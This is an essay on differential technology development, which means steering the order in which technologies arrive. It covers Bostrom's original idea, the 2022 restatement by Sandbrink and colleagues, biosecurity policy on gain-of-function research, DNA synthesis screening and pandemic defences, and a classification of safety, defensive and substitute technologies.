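# Differential technology development as a responsible innovation principle

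## What is differential technology development, and who restated it in 2022?

Differential technology development is a proposal to reduce the dangers of technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. A government or research funder that adopts it tries to speed up inventions that protect people and slow down those that endanger them, so that the protection is ready when the danger comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. In 2022, five researchers, most of them at Oxford, restated it as a principle of responsible innovation, a tradition in research policy in which innovators and the public are meant to steer research by shared values and its foreseeable effects.

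Anders Sandberg, one of the five, gives a historical example in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that accompanies their paper. European ships carried infections to the Americas centuries before anyone had a vaccine. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. Had vaccines come first, he argues, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. That claim is a little strong, since somebody would still have had to vaccinate the crews or the people they met. But the example illustrates the proposal, because both histories end with ships and vaccines, and far fewer people die in the one where vaccines come first.

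People acted on this idea long before it had a name. Sandberg's earliest example is the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period. Its members tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they also developed and spread techniques for defending besieged cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Nielsen (2024) likewise credits Bostrom's 2002 paper with the term but not the concept.

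### Bostrom's version and existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. On Bostrom's account, a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, and neither would a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

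Humanity learned to manage ordinary dangers by trial and error, but that doesn't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it, so precautions have to be in place beforehand. Bostrom feared that in at least one field, nanotechnology, they would arrive after the danger. He expected mature nanotechnology to allow people to build self-copying robots the size of bacteria that could destroy the biosphere. Such a robot looked considerably easier to make than a worldwide defence against it, so the world would probably be vulnerable for a period before the defence was ready.

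Bostrom proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. His 2002 paper, as quoted in *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, this meant deploying defences before many independent powers could attack. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying agents of biological warfare for as long as possible. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless countries he regarded as responsible made them. He saw both nanotechnology and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field,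 as dangerous, but he wanted superintelligence to come first. He argued that it could shorten the period of vulnerability, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.

Bostrom's second statement, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is more general. He asks not only whether anyone will develop a technology but also when, by whom and in what context, and notes that policymakers can affect all of these by "turning funding spigots on or off". He therefore proposes paying attention to how fast technologies develop relative to one another. In both works, he is most concerned with existential dangers.

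Another of Sandberg's imagined histories fits this version better than the vaccine example does. If space rocketry had come before nuclear weapons, there is at least some chance that people would have settled beyond Earth by the time they could fight a nuclear war, which would then have been much less likely to end humanity. I find it hard to give this example much weight, because rockets also deliver warheads, and a world that already had mature rocketry when the first atomic bomb was built might have had less time to be careful.

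### Why order matters if everything gets invented

Sandberg explains the interest in delaying dangerous technologies, rather than preventing them, through the technology completion conjecture, whose wording he takes from Bostrom (2009). It holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is right, nobody can keep a dangerous capability out of the world forever, but people can still influence when it arrives.

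Sandberg supports the conjecture with old ideas that later became real. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. J. B. S. Haldane wrote about genetic engineering for human health in 1923, and doctors now practise gene therapy. Because these examples are all successes, they cannot show how many feasible ideas nobody ever took up. Sandberg concedes that the conjecture is strictly false, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts while time and resources are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. But he thinks the important question is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that it wanted, even if only one person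 or a small group wanted it.

The conjecture concerns capabilities, not the technologies that provide them. People who want electricity will get it, but not necessarily from coal. A safer technology that meets the same need could therefore permanently replace a dangerous one without contradicting the conjecture. This does not help when the capability itself is dangerous, as with a weapon.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that if a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, researchers will reply that the cut is futile because somebody else will do the work. He notices that they almost never say this about an increase in funding. Self-interest may explain the double standard, but he also offers another explanation. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that sponsors it and a larger total harm to the world. If the country expects others to build it anyway,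 it will expect to suffer the harm regardless, so even a largely altruistic government may decide to take the benefit.

That reasoning leaves out timing, which can change the harm a technology does even when its arrival is certain. In an invented example, a new weapon brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence exists. If the defence comes thirty years after the weapon, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If it comes ten years after, the chance is just under 10 per cent. Both the weapon and the defence exist at the end in either case. A funder could shorten the gap by twenty years by delaying the weapon, hastening the defence, or both.

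Bringing both forward by the same number of years would leave the interval unchanged. *Differential technological development* also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who makes a related point about progress in general. He argues that replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would make the nineteenth century more pleasant to live in, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. He concludes that changes in the direction of progress matter much more for the distant future than changes in its overall speed.

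None of this requires the conjecture to be true. If it is false, some delays may be permanent, which would be even better if the technology is dangerous enough. Sandberg himself calls the threat of world-ending inventions a good reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true.

### The restated principle

*Differential technology development*, a 2022 preprint by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg, states the principle as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". This wording no longer mentions existential risk, and the scope is considerably broader. Sandbrink and his colleagues call a technology risk-increasing if it harms society insidiously or could cause a catastrophe, and their leading example of success is preferentially advancing low-emission technologies to limit climate change. They also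 illustrate the principle with replacements for ozone-depleting substances, whereas Bostrom had used the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of a risk that is not existential.

"Interactions" is the word that needs explaining. Sandberg's chapter describes three direct kinds:

- **Dependence.** One technology cannot exist without another, as the telegraph cannot exist without electricity. Inventors can sometimes foresee this: Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that heavier-than-air flying machines would need motors with enough force for their weight.
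- **Modification.** One technology changes what another does. Radio made the telephone mobile.
- **Substitution.** One technology does the job of another. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary.

When one technology depends on another, part of the order of development is fixed. No policy could have produced the telegraph before electricity. But dependence also means that delaying a necessary component delays whatever needs it. A modification can make a dangerous technology safer, and it does more good if it is available before the dangerous version spreads. A substitute can remove the reason for using the dangerous technology at all.

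Technologies also affect one another through markets and institutions. The first to arrive often attracts the investment, sets the standard and gains many users who are hard for later rivals to win over. It also shapes public attitudes and the regulations that later technologies face. A safer design that arrives second may therefore have to be much better than the first to displace it.

Policy can influence the order in which technologies develop more in some cases than in others. Independent inventors sometimes reach the same result at about the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people want it. Other inventions go unused for long periods although people know how to make them. Sandberg's example is semaphore systems for long-distance communication. He adds that many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so their order depends largely on chance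 and policy could potentially change it.

The authors want decision-makers to assess a technology portfolio, meaning a set of technologies considered together with their effects on one another. Earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape technologies one at a time. Within a portfolio, the authors single out three kinds of technology. Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology to make it less harmful, defensive technologies reduce its risk without modifying it, and substitute technologies offer similar benefits at less risk.

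### The authors and their paper

Sandbrink, the lead author, is a biosecurity researcher who was then at Oxford University's Nuffield Department of Medicine and the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre directed by Bostrom that researched large-scale risks. A biography from the European Leadership Network also lists advisory work for the UK Cabinet Office and Google DeepMind. Hobbs also worked at that institute, Swett at altLabs in Berkeley, California, and Dafoe at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg had posts at several Oxford institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute and Reuben College.

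They dated the manuscript 8 September 2022 and posted it on SSRN, an online archive for working papers, on 9 October. SSRN lists a December 2023 revision of *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) with a new subtitle and abstract. The journal *Science and Public Policy* published the peer-reviewed article on 30 July 2024 under the title *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), which is also the article's term for the approach. Sandberg wrote his chapter while the paper was under review and based it partly on the preprint.

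In a forum post announcing the preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues write that people had already discussed the idea fairly widely, "but within a limited community", and that they wanted to make it accessible to researchers and policymakers elsewhere. To their knowledge, theirs was the first academic article to attempt a comprehensive statement of the principle. That claim is modest and plausible. Bostrom had already published the idea in a journal and a book, but Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues treated it at length and asked in which settings anyone could carry it out. They addressed their answer to governments that fund research or regulate technology, philanthropic funders, and companies with social responsibility programmes.

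The authors belonged to the community the idea came from. They credit comments from meetings at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, funded Sandbrink's doctoral research. They considered the names "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress" but chose a version of Bostrom's term because they thought it would fit best into the literature on responsible innovation, whose readers they hoped to reach. They also saw merit in a broad definition of technology that includes methods, techniques and the design of institutions, which would let a funder count a better inspection procedure as well as a better vaccine.

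## Why did the restatement come from biosecurity?

Sandbrink came to the principle from biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease. Much of the research that worries people in this field is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* that the platforms biologists use to develop vaccines and enzymes could be redirected by someone who wants to cause harm. A government that banned every such platform would lose the vaccines too. Governments have more room to influence whether the means of stopping a pandemic arrive before the means of causing one.

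Sandbrink drew the connection himself in Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, a podcast interview he gave while finishing some of his work on the principle. For biosecurity, he said, the principle essentially means not developing the capability to create pandemics until people can robustly contain them. The other guest, Kevin Esvelt, who directs a biotechnology group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shortened this to "Delay, detect, defend". Esvelt expects delay to fail eventually because he thinks some well-meaning scientist will publish the blueprint of a virus that could cause a pandemic, but he values delay because it leaves time to build detection systems and defences. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that this time may be short, because on current trends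 tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the necessary information within a decade.

### Risks that no single project carries

Governments built their biosecurity rules around lists of dangerous pathogens and equipment. Hofman-Bang and colleagues trace this to twentieth-century weapons programmes, in which states worked on a limited set of agents in specialised facilities. Lists suited that threat, and the difficulty of the work gave further protection. Iraq produced biological agents in bulk but struggled to disseminate them, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly despite its money and trained scientists. Since then, cheaper DNA synthesis, gene editing and automation have spread these capabilities to ordinary university and company laboratories, so lists now cover less of the danger.

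In his doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), Sandbrink says the difficulty is that oversight works one project at a time, with a committee deciding whether each proposed experiment is too dangerous. He thinks this works for plainly high-risk research but misses risks that build up across many projects. His examples include discovering viruses in wildlife and engineering viruses for vaccines and gene therapy. If a gene therapist with no interest in pathogens improves a method for engineering harmless viruses, someone else may be able to apply it to a pathogen. A committee could approve many such projects, be right about nearly all of them, and still help make dangerous viruses easier to create.

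One remedy, proposed in a policy paper with Sandbrink as its corresponding author, is to extend the official category of "dual-use research of concern" to techniques that scientists could feasibly transfer to harmful pathogens. But identifying a risk also draws attention to it. Esvelt said in the interview that he and Sandbrink often debated how publicly to warn about risks, because a warning that deters careful scientists may also prompt reckless people to try the work. This is a problem for any policy that depends on identifying risk-increasing technologies in advance, since a public list of them would also give such people ideas.

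Sandbrink wanted to create delay by stopping the riskiest research, restricting access to the genomes and materials needed for misuse, and moving research money towards safer projects.

### Esvelt's case against identifying pandemic viruses

Esvelt's example of research to stop is the search for animal viruses that could cause a human pandemic. He grants that finding such a virus could do some good. People could avoid the animals that carry it, and companies could start work on vaccines and drugs, although nobody could test whether a vaccine protects people from a virus that has never infected anyone. He then makes the generous assumption that identifying a virus would let the world prevent it from ever spreading to humans.

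The trouble, he argues, is that researchers would have to publish the genome and their evidence before anyone would believe them and act. Tens of thousands of people have the skills to make a virus from that information. He puts numbers on both sides:

- Nature probably holds hundreds of viruses capable of causing a pandemic, so he gives any one of them a 1 in 100 chance of doing so naturally this century. Perfect prevention of that virus therefore averts 0.01 expected pandemics.
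- He supposes that publication brings a 1 per cent chance of deliberate misuse each year. Over a hundred years that adds up to 1 expected pandemic.

Esvelt concludes that the research would kill about a hundred times as many people as it saved. The one deliberate pandemic expected in the century is an average. If the risk is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and the possibility of two or more brings the average to 1.

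This result depends most on the yearly chance of misuse, which is a guess that Esvelt poses as a question. Nobody could have estimated it from past cases because, by his account, no credible blueprint of this kind was yet public. The research's harms and benefits would balance at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, so defending the research requires believing that the true risk is at least a hundred times lower than he supposes, or that the benefits are larger.

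His figure for natural emergence seems better supported. A few hundred viruses with a 1 in 100 chance each would produce a few natural pandemics a century, which roughly matches the historical record. But 1 in 100 is an average, and virus hunters try to find the viruses most likely to emerge. If they identified one with a 1 in 10 chance, the gap would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold.

The length of the period does not change the comparison. If the world could stop any outbreak after thirty years, identification would avert 0.003 natural pandemics and cause 0.3 deliberate ones, which is still a hundred caused for each one averted. But the total harm would be 70 per cent lower, which is a strong reason to develop the defences quickly.

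Esvelt also treats all pandemics as equally deadly, although a deliberate release at several airports could be worse than a natural outbreak, and early access to the genome might help vaccine developers. The risks of several publications also do not simply add up, because someone who wants to cause a pandemic needs only one blueprint. A tenth blueprint is therefore probably less dangerous than the first.

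The easiest assumption to change is that the benefits require publication. Later in the interview, Sandbrink proposes giving sensitive genomes only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases restrict access to patient records. Esvelt adds that developers of vaccines and drugs rarely need a complete genome. If restricted sharing worked, scientists could keep much of the benefit with far less risk. His calculation is therefore a better argument against open publication than against identifying the viruses.

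### The scientists' reply and the 2026 funding ban

A related dispute concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that make it more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect new hosts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026) explains that scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare countermeasures for an outbreak. Esvelt accepts that learning more about a threat has almost always helped people, but he considers pandemic viruses an exception because understanding their biology has not produced reliable defences.

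The United States government has largely sided with him. A presidential order of May 2025 led to a policy, dated 20 July 2026, that ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the potential benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks and that nobody should undertake it "in any circumstance". CIDRAP reported that the government planned to implement the policy in mid-November.

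ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and would impede the country's response to infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe, instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. Better facilities would reduce accidents but do little about the misuse of published results, which is Esvelt's main worry. Not all virologists agree with ASM. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and notes that most of its seven categories of prohibited research already appeared in the Fink Report of 2004.

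The policy partly addresses Sandbrink's complaint about lists. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it may apply to work on any biological agent, and institutions must check all their life sciences projects against its criteria. Borderline work can still receive funding after an independent review. But each project is still judged separately. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving particular dangerous outcomes, so a project that slightly improved a transferable method would probably pass. For now the policy also covers only federally supported research, although a working group will consider rules for private funding.

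### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Restricting access to materials is another way to gain time, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whole fields of research. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and some make it on site with benchtop machines. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If they find a match, a specialist examines the customer's purpose and background before the company decides whether to fill the order. Hofman-Bang and colleagues see DNA synthesis as a promising chokepoint because so many kinds of biological engineering depend on it. They also warn that databases of known pathogens will miss harmful sequences unlike any they contain.

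*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first private screening efforts to the years after 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus. Companies later formed a consortium whose members agreed to screen, but *Safety by design* (Hoffmann, Diggans and colleagues, 2023) reported that as late as 2023 no government required it. The paper also described voluntary screening as fragile, because a responsible company bore an expense that its rivals could avoid. The price of DNA had fallen, but the cost of screening had not, because false alarms took up the time of highly trained staff. Gammack, writing from inside the industry in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, likewise complains that a provider that skips the checks may win the order.

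Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, which aims to remove the expense of screening DNA orders by offering automated screening for free. It uses cryptography to hide the customer's order from the screener and the list of hazards from everyone else. A curator could then add a newly discovered hazard to the list without making it public, which would ease the problem that warnings about a hazard also inform people who might misuse it.

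The United States has moved from recommending screening towards requiring it, though gaps remain. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research money, and the presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test both suppliers and screening systems. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

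It still does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to close that gap by reconciling two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and the industry has been asking for a law too. Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in favour of one, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several large AI companies, among others. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays reactions to the November policy from a report in *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and that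 synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

Hofman-Bang and colleagues list guidance or legislation on synthesis screening in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market. But wide coverage is still a goal. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of providers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

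### Defences against a pandemic of any origin

The time gained from screening and funding bans is useful only if somebody uses it to build defences. In the interview, Sandbrink gave most weight to preparations that help whether a pandemic is natural, accidental or deliberate. A measure deserves less weight if it reduces the risk of a natural pandemic but increases the risk of a deliberate one, as he believes gain-of-function research does.

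He and Esvelt doubted that vaccines alone would be enough. The Omicron variant infected over a quarter of Americans within a hundred days of scientists sequencing it, by Esvelt's account, whereas the first Covid vaccines took about a year. Both still supported vaccine research, and Esvelt saw particular value in vaccines that cover whole families of viruses. GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* goes further, arguing that rapid vaccines and N95 masks would reliably fail against two kinds of pandemic. In one, a lethal and highly contagious virus frightens essential workers into staying at home, so basic services collapse. In the other, a virus with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices.

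Early detection would matter most against a virus that spreads unnoticed. Ordinary surveillance tests for known pathogens, so it can miss a new one. Esvelt's proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory would instead sequence all the genetic material in samples such as airport wastewater and look for fragments that are becoming exponentially more common. Anything that spreads from person to person on its own must show that pattern at some stage, so the method can find threats nobody has thought to look for. Many harmless things also show the pattern for a while, so people would have to examine the alarms. The method is also expensive, and Esvelt conceded that public health agencies can get its everyday benefits more cheaply by other means.

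Protective equipment is meant to keep essential services from collapsing. Esvelt wants gear good enough for the workers who provide food, water, power, health care and policing, perhaps a tenth of the population, to keep working through several outbreaks as contagious as measles. It would have to be affordable, comfortable enough to wear all day and easy to remove without contamination. He regards this as an engineering problem, not a scientific one. Getting people to trust the equipment, and the officials recommending it, might be harder.

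Esvelt was most hopeful about far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 230 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it appears to kill microbes in the air and on surfaces without getting far enough into human skin or eyes to do harm. At the time of the interview, an early study had found no increase in skin cancer in hairless mice exposed to it for more than a year. Esvelt wanted much more evidence on eyes, wounds and skin microbes before anyone installed it widely. If it proved safe and cheap, employers would have a reason to buy it even if the catastrophe it is mainly meant to stop never came, since it could also reduce colds and sick days.

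### Letting funders choose between projects

Sandbrink's remaining way to delay danger is the closest to the restated principle. He said that funders usually judge a project's promise first and check its risks afterwards. He wanted them to compare the benefits and risks of all the candidate projects together and prefer the safest of the promising ones. For example, a funder of gene therapy might favour approaches that don't involve engineering viruses. He described this as differential technology development "to some extent in action".

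The thesis draws on climate policy to develop the idea. Sandbrink treats dual-use risk as a negative externality, a harm that, like the damage from carbon emissions, falls on people outside the project. Researchers have little reason to consider such harm unless someone gives them an incentive. He suggests that funders sort research into tiers of dual-use risk and use the tiers to break ties between projects on the edge of being funded. Researchers who expected this would have a reason to propose safer work.

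A funder gives up almost nothing by using safety as a tiebreaker between two equally good projects, but a tiebreaker changes only close decisions. Sandbrink claimed in the interview that comparing projects could reduce risk without sacrificing benefits, which is plausible only where there is a safer way to get the same benefit. Where the riskier project is much more promising, the funder still has to decide how much benefit to give up for safety.

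Biology made this kind of choice unusually practical. The hazard, a virus that can spread between people, is identifiable even when the research that contributes to it is scattered. Protective equipment and cleaner air work whatever the virus's origin, so a government can pay for them without first determining how likely an attack is. Public agencies and foundations already choose between competing proposals, so they could favour safer research without new powers to forbid anything. The restatement's technology portfolio applies the same comparison to technologies in general.

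## What separates safety, defensive and substitute technologies?

A funder comparing technologies in a portfolio needs to know how each one affects the risks posed by the others. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risks from a risk-increasing technology. A safety technology modifies it, a defensive technology leaves it unchanged, and a substitute replaces it. The risk-increasing technology may do insidious harm or threaten a catastrophe.

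A coal-fired power station does insidious harm, because it adds a little to climate change every day in normal operation. A nuclear weapon counts as risk-increasing because it could cause a catastrophe, even though that may never happen. Funders can more easily tell whether a remedy works for the power station, because engineers can measure its emissions before and after a change. Nobody can count the unauthorised explosions that a better lock on a nuclear weapon has prevented.

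Unlike safety and defensive technologies, a substitute must both lower the risk and provide much of what people wanted from the original technology. A candle has low emissions, for example, but it is not a substitute for a coal-fired power station because it does not supply electricity.

### Sorting a technology

A funder can apply these definitions in four steps:

1. Name the risk, and say who bears it.
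2. Name the technology that causes it.
3. Ask whether the candidate reduces the risk by modifying that technology (safety), leaving it unchanged (defensive) or replacing it (substitute).
4. Ask what new risk the candidate brings.

Whether a technology counts as safety, defensive or substitute depends on the risk in question, so the risk has to be named first. In their 2024 article, Sandbrink and colleagues accordingly describe their approach as a way to reduce "specific risks" across a portfolio. An N95 mask is a defensive technology against an engineered virus. It works just as well against a virus that jumped to humans from a bat, but in that case it fits none of the three definitions because no technology caused the risk.

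The same work can reduce one risk and increase another. For example, engineering viruses for vaccines, a case study in *Panoptic dual-use management*, can reduce the risk of lacking a vaccine but increase the risk of misuse. Whether such work counts as defensive depends on which of these risks one chooses to judge it by.

*Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, defines defensive technology more loosely, as anything that preserves the status quo. That includes sprinklers, which protect a building from accidental fires. The essay raises a related objection, that the status quo is not always worth preserving. Encryption that keeps biosecurity secrets from hackers can also hide images of child abuse, and a tool that predicts threats to society can predict an uprising against a dictator.

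The definitions from Sandbrink and his colleagues avoid some of this trouble, since a technology can reduce a named risk whatever anyone thinks of the status quo, but they do not specify whose losses count. A dictator could describe encrypted messaging as a technology that increases the risk of an uprising, and surveillance software as the defence against it. It therefore helps to state who bears the risk before classifying a technology.

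Remedies bring risks of their own, possibly many. *The low‐carbon risk society* describes twelve risk trade-offs for each of three remedies: solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficient renovation. Some of these trade-offs move a risk from one group to another. For example, electric cars may clean up the air in a city while the power station that charges them pollutes a village.

A technology's class is therefore a weak guide to whether it deserves funding. In their revised preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues present differential technology development as one way to generate options, which then need "more holistic consideration".

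### Four examples

Sandberg discusses all four technologies in the table below. He does not assign quantum-safe encryption to a class, so its class here is inferred from the definitions, as are the new risks in the last column.

| Candidate | Named risk | Technology that causes it | Effect on that technology | Class | Possible new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture at a power station | Climate change | Fossil-fuel power station | Modifies it | Safety | Owners keep the station running for longer |
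| Permissive action link | Unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon | Nuclear weapon | Modifies it | Safety | The lock blocks an authorised user |
| Quantum-safe encryption | Exposure of encrypted secrets | Quantum computer | Leaves it unchanged | Defensive | New methods contain undiscovered flaws |
| Non-viral delivery of animal vaccines | Accident or misuse involving engineered viruses that spread | Transmissible vaccine | Replaces it | Substitute | Vaccines reach fewer animals, so more disease remains |

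Carbon capture is clearly a safety technology, because the power station burns the same fuel but added equipment catches the carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. A machine that removes carbon dioxide from the open air is defensive, because it leaves power stations unchanged. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, describe such removal as one step away from cutting emissions. They also discuss solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. It would be defensive too, although it would leave both the power stations and the carbon dioxide in place and, in their view, only mask the problem.

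A defensive technology, such as carbon dioxide removal, can weaken the case for better remedies. *Overshoot and Recover* warns that people may treat removing carbon dioxide later as a replacement for cutting emissions now, when it is at best a complement. Most scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement's goals already rely on later removal, with no guarantee that it will prove feasible. A government that made this mistake would delay the substitutes that could make removal unnecessary.

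A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The earliest ones were little more than locks in the weapon's control and firing systems, and later designs also encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly. The links guard against a thief or a disobedient officer but not against a nuclear war that a government orders, so they are a safety technology only for the risk of unauthorised use.

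American weapons began to receive these locks in the 1960s. Although the locks were mandatory, Sandberg writes that the armed forces resented them and that implementation lagged for many years. The resentment is understandable, since a lock meant to stop a thief could also stop an officer who had a valid order but the wrong code. Citing the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, Sandberg adds that somebody may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. If so, the locks modified the weapons but barely reduced the risk, so they did not yet meet the definition of a safety technology.

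Sandberg takes from this a common saying in security engineering, that security should be "built in, not bolt-on". He thinks safety technologies are often useless if they arrive after a project has settled into its design, and he calls this a small-scale form of differential technology development. He thinks this is even more true of how an organisation handles security. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* describes a similar approach, Safe-by-Design, which treats safety as an active concern throughout the innovation process and the life of the product. For nuclear weapons, that would have meant winning over the officers who handled them as well as designing a good lock.

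Quantum-safe encryption is harder to classify. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to break nearly all current encryption. The Information Trust Institute's *Quantum Risk Research* describes a narrower threat to widely deployed public-key systems, which let two computers communicate securely without having shared a secret beforehand. Cryptographers are designing replacements that should withstand a quantum computer. These are defensive technologies because they leave the source of the risk, the quantum computer, unchanged, even though they take the place of older encryption.

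Post-quantum cryptography is a defence that has to be in place well before a quantum computer can break today's encryption, because an adversary can store encrypted data now and read it once such a computer exists. Envisioning's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes this problem, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose the computer arrives in T years and a message must stay secret for S years. The old encryption is good enough only for messages sent within the next T − S years. If T is 15 and S is 10, an organisation has five years to switch. If S is 25, it is already ten years late, and switching now won't protect copies that an adversary has already stored. Envisioning notes that equipment in power grids and factories may still be handling sensitive information twenty or thirty years after installation, so some organisations may be in this position.

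Transmissible vaccines are modified viruses that would immunise wild animals by spreading from one to another. Their proponents see them as a cheap way to fight disease in the species that harbour it. Sandberg considers the biosecurity risk clear and suggests that delivery without a virus could achieve the same end more safely. Whether that method counts as a substitute depends on how the end is defined. A non-viral vaccine may immunise an animal well, but it presumably has to reach each animal separately, whereas a transmissible vaccine would be cheap because it spreads by itself. For someone who wants to vaccinate every bat in a region, the safer method may be too expensive to offer similar benefits.

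Sandberg adds that, if scientists use viruses anyway, it would be "a good substitute" to make the modifications non-heritable, so that the virus's descendants do not carry them. On his own definitions this looks like a safety technology, because it modifies the viral vaccine. He could reply that the new virus is a different product that replaces the old one. *Beyond Defensive Technology* similarly suggests landmines that deactivate themselves after a time as a possible substitute, although such a mine could equally be an ordinary one with a timer added. The line between modifying a technology and replacing it depends on how different a new version must be to count as a new technology.

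### Is a seat belt part of the car?

The line between safety and defensive technologies is also unclear. Sandberg calls seat belts, crumple zones, safety glass and airbags defensive because they add features without changing the car's basic technology. But a crumple zone is a part of the car's body that engineers design to fold in a crash. His reasoning would also make his own examples of safety technologies defensive, since a permissive action link does not change the basic technology of a nuclear explosive and carbon capture does not change how coal burns.

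Whether something counts as a safety or a defensive technology depends on where one draws the boundary of the original technology. A seat belt is defensive if "the car" means only the engine, wheels and steering, but it is a safety technology if "the car" means the whole vehicle as sold. Sandberg's treatment of monitoring raises the same difficulty. He counts tools for verifying compliance as safety technologies, which fits a tamper-proof meter inside a machine better than a satellite that photographs the machine without modifying it.

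Most of his sorting makes sense if safety technologies act on the source of a harm and defensive technologies protect whoever is exposed to it. The nuclear lock makes an explosion less likely and carbon capture reduces emissions from the chimney, so both act at the source. A seat belt protects the person inside the car but does not prevent the crash. This distinction is reasonable, but it is not the one in the definitions, and it leaves crumple zones between the two categories because they protect people by changing how the car behaves in a crash.

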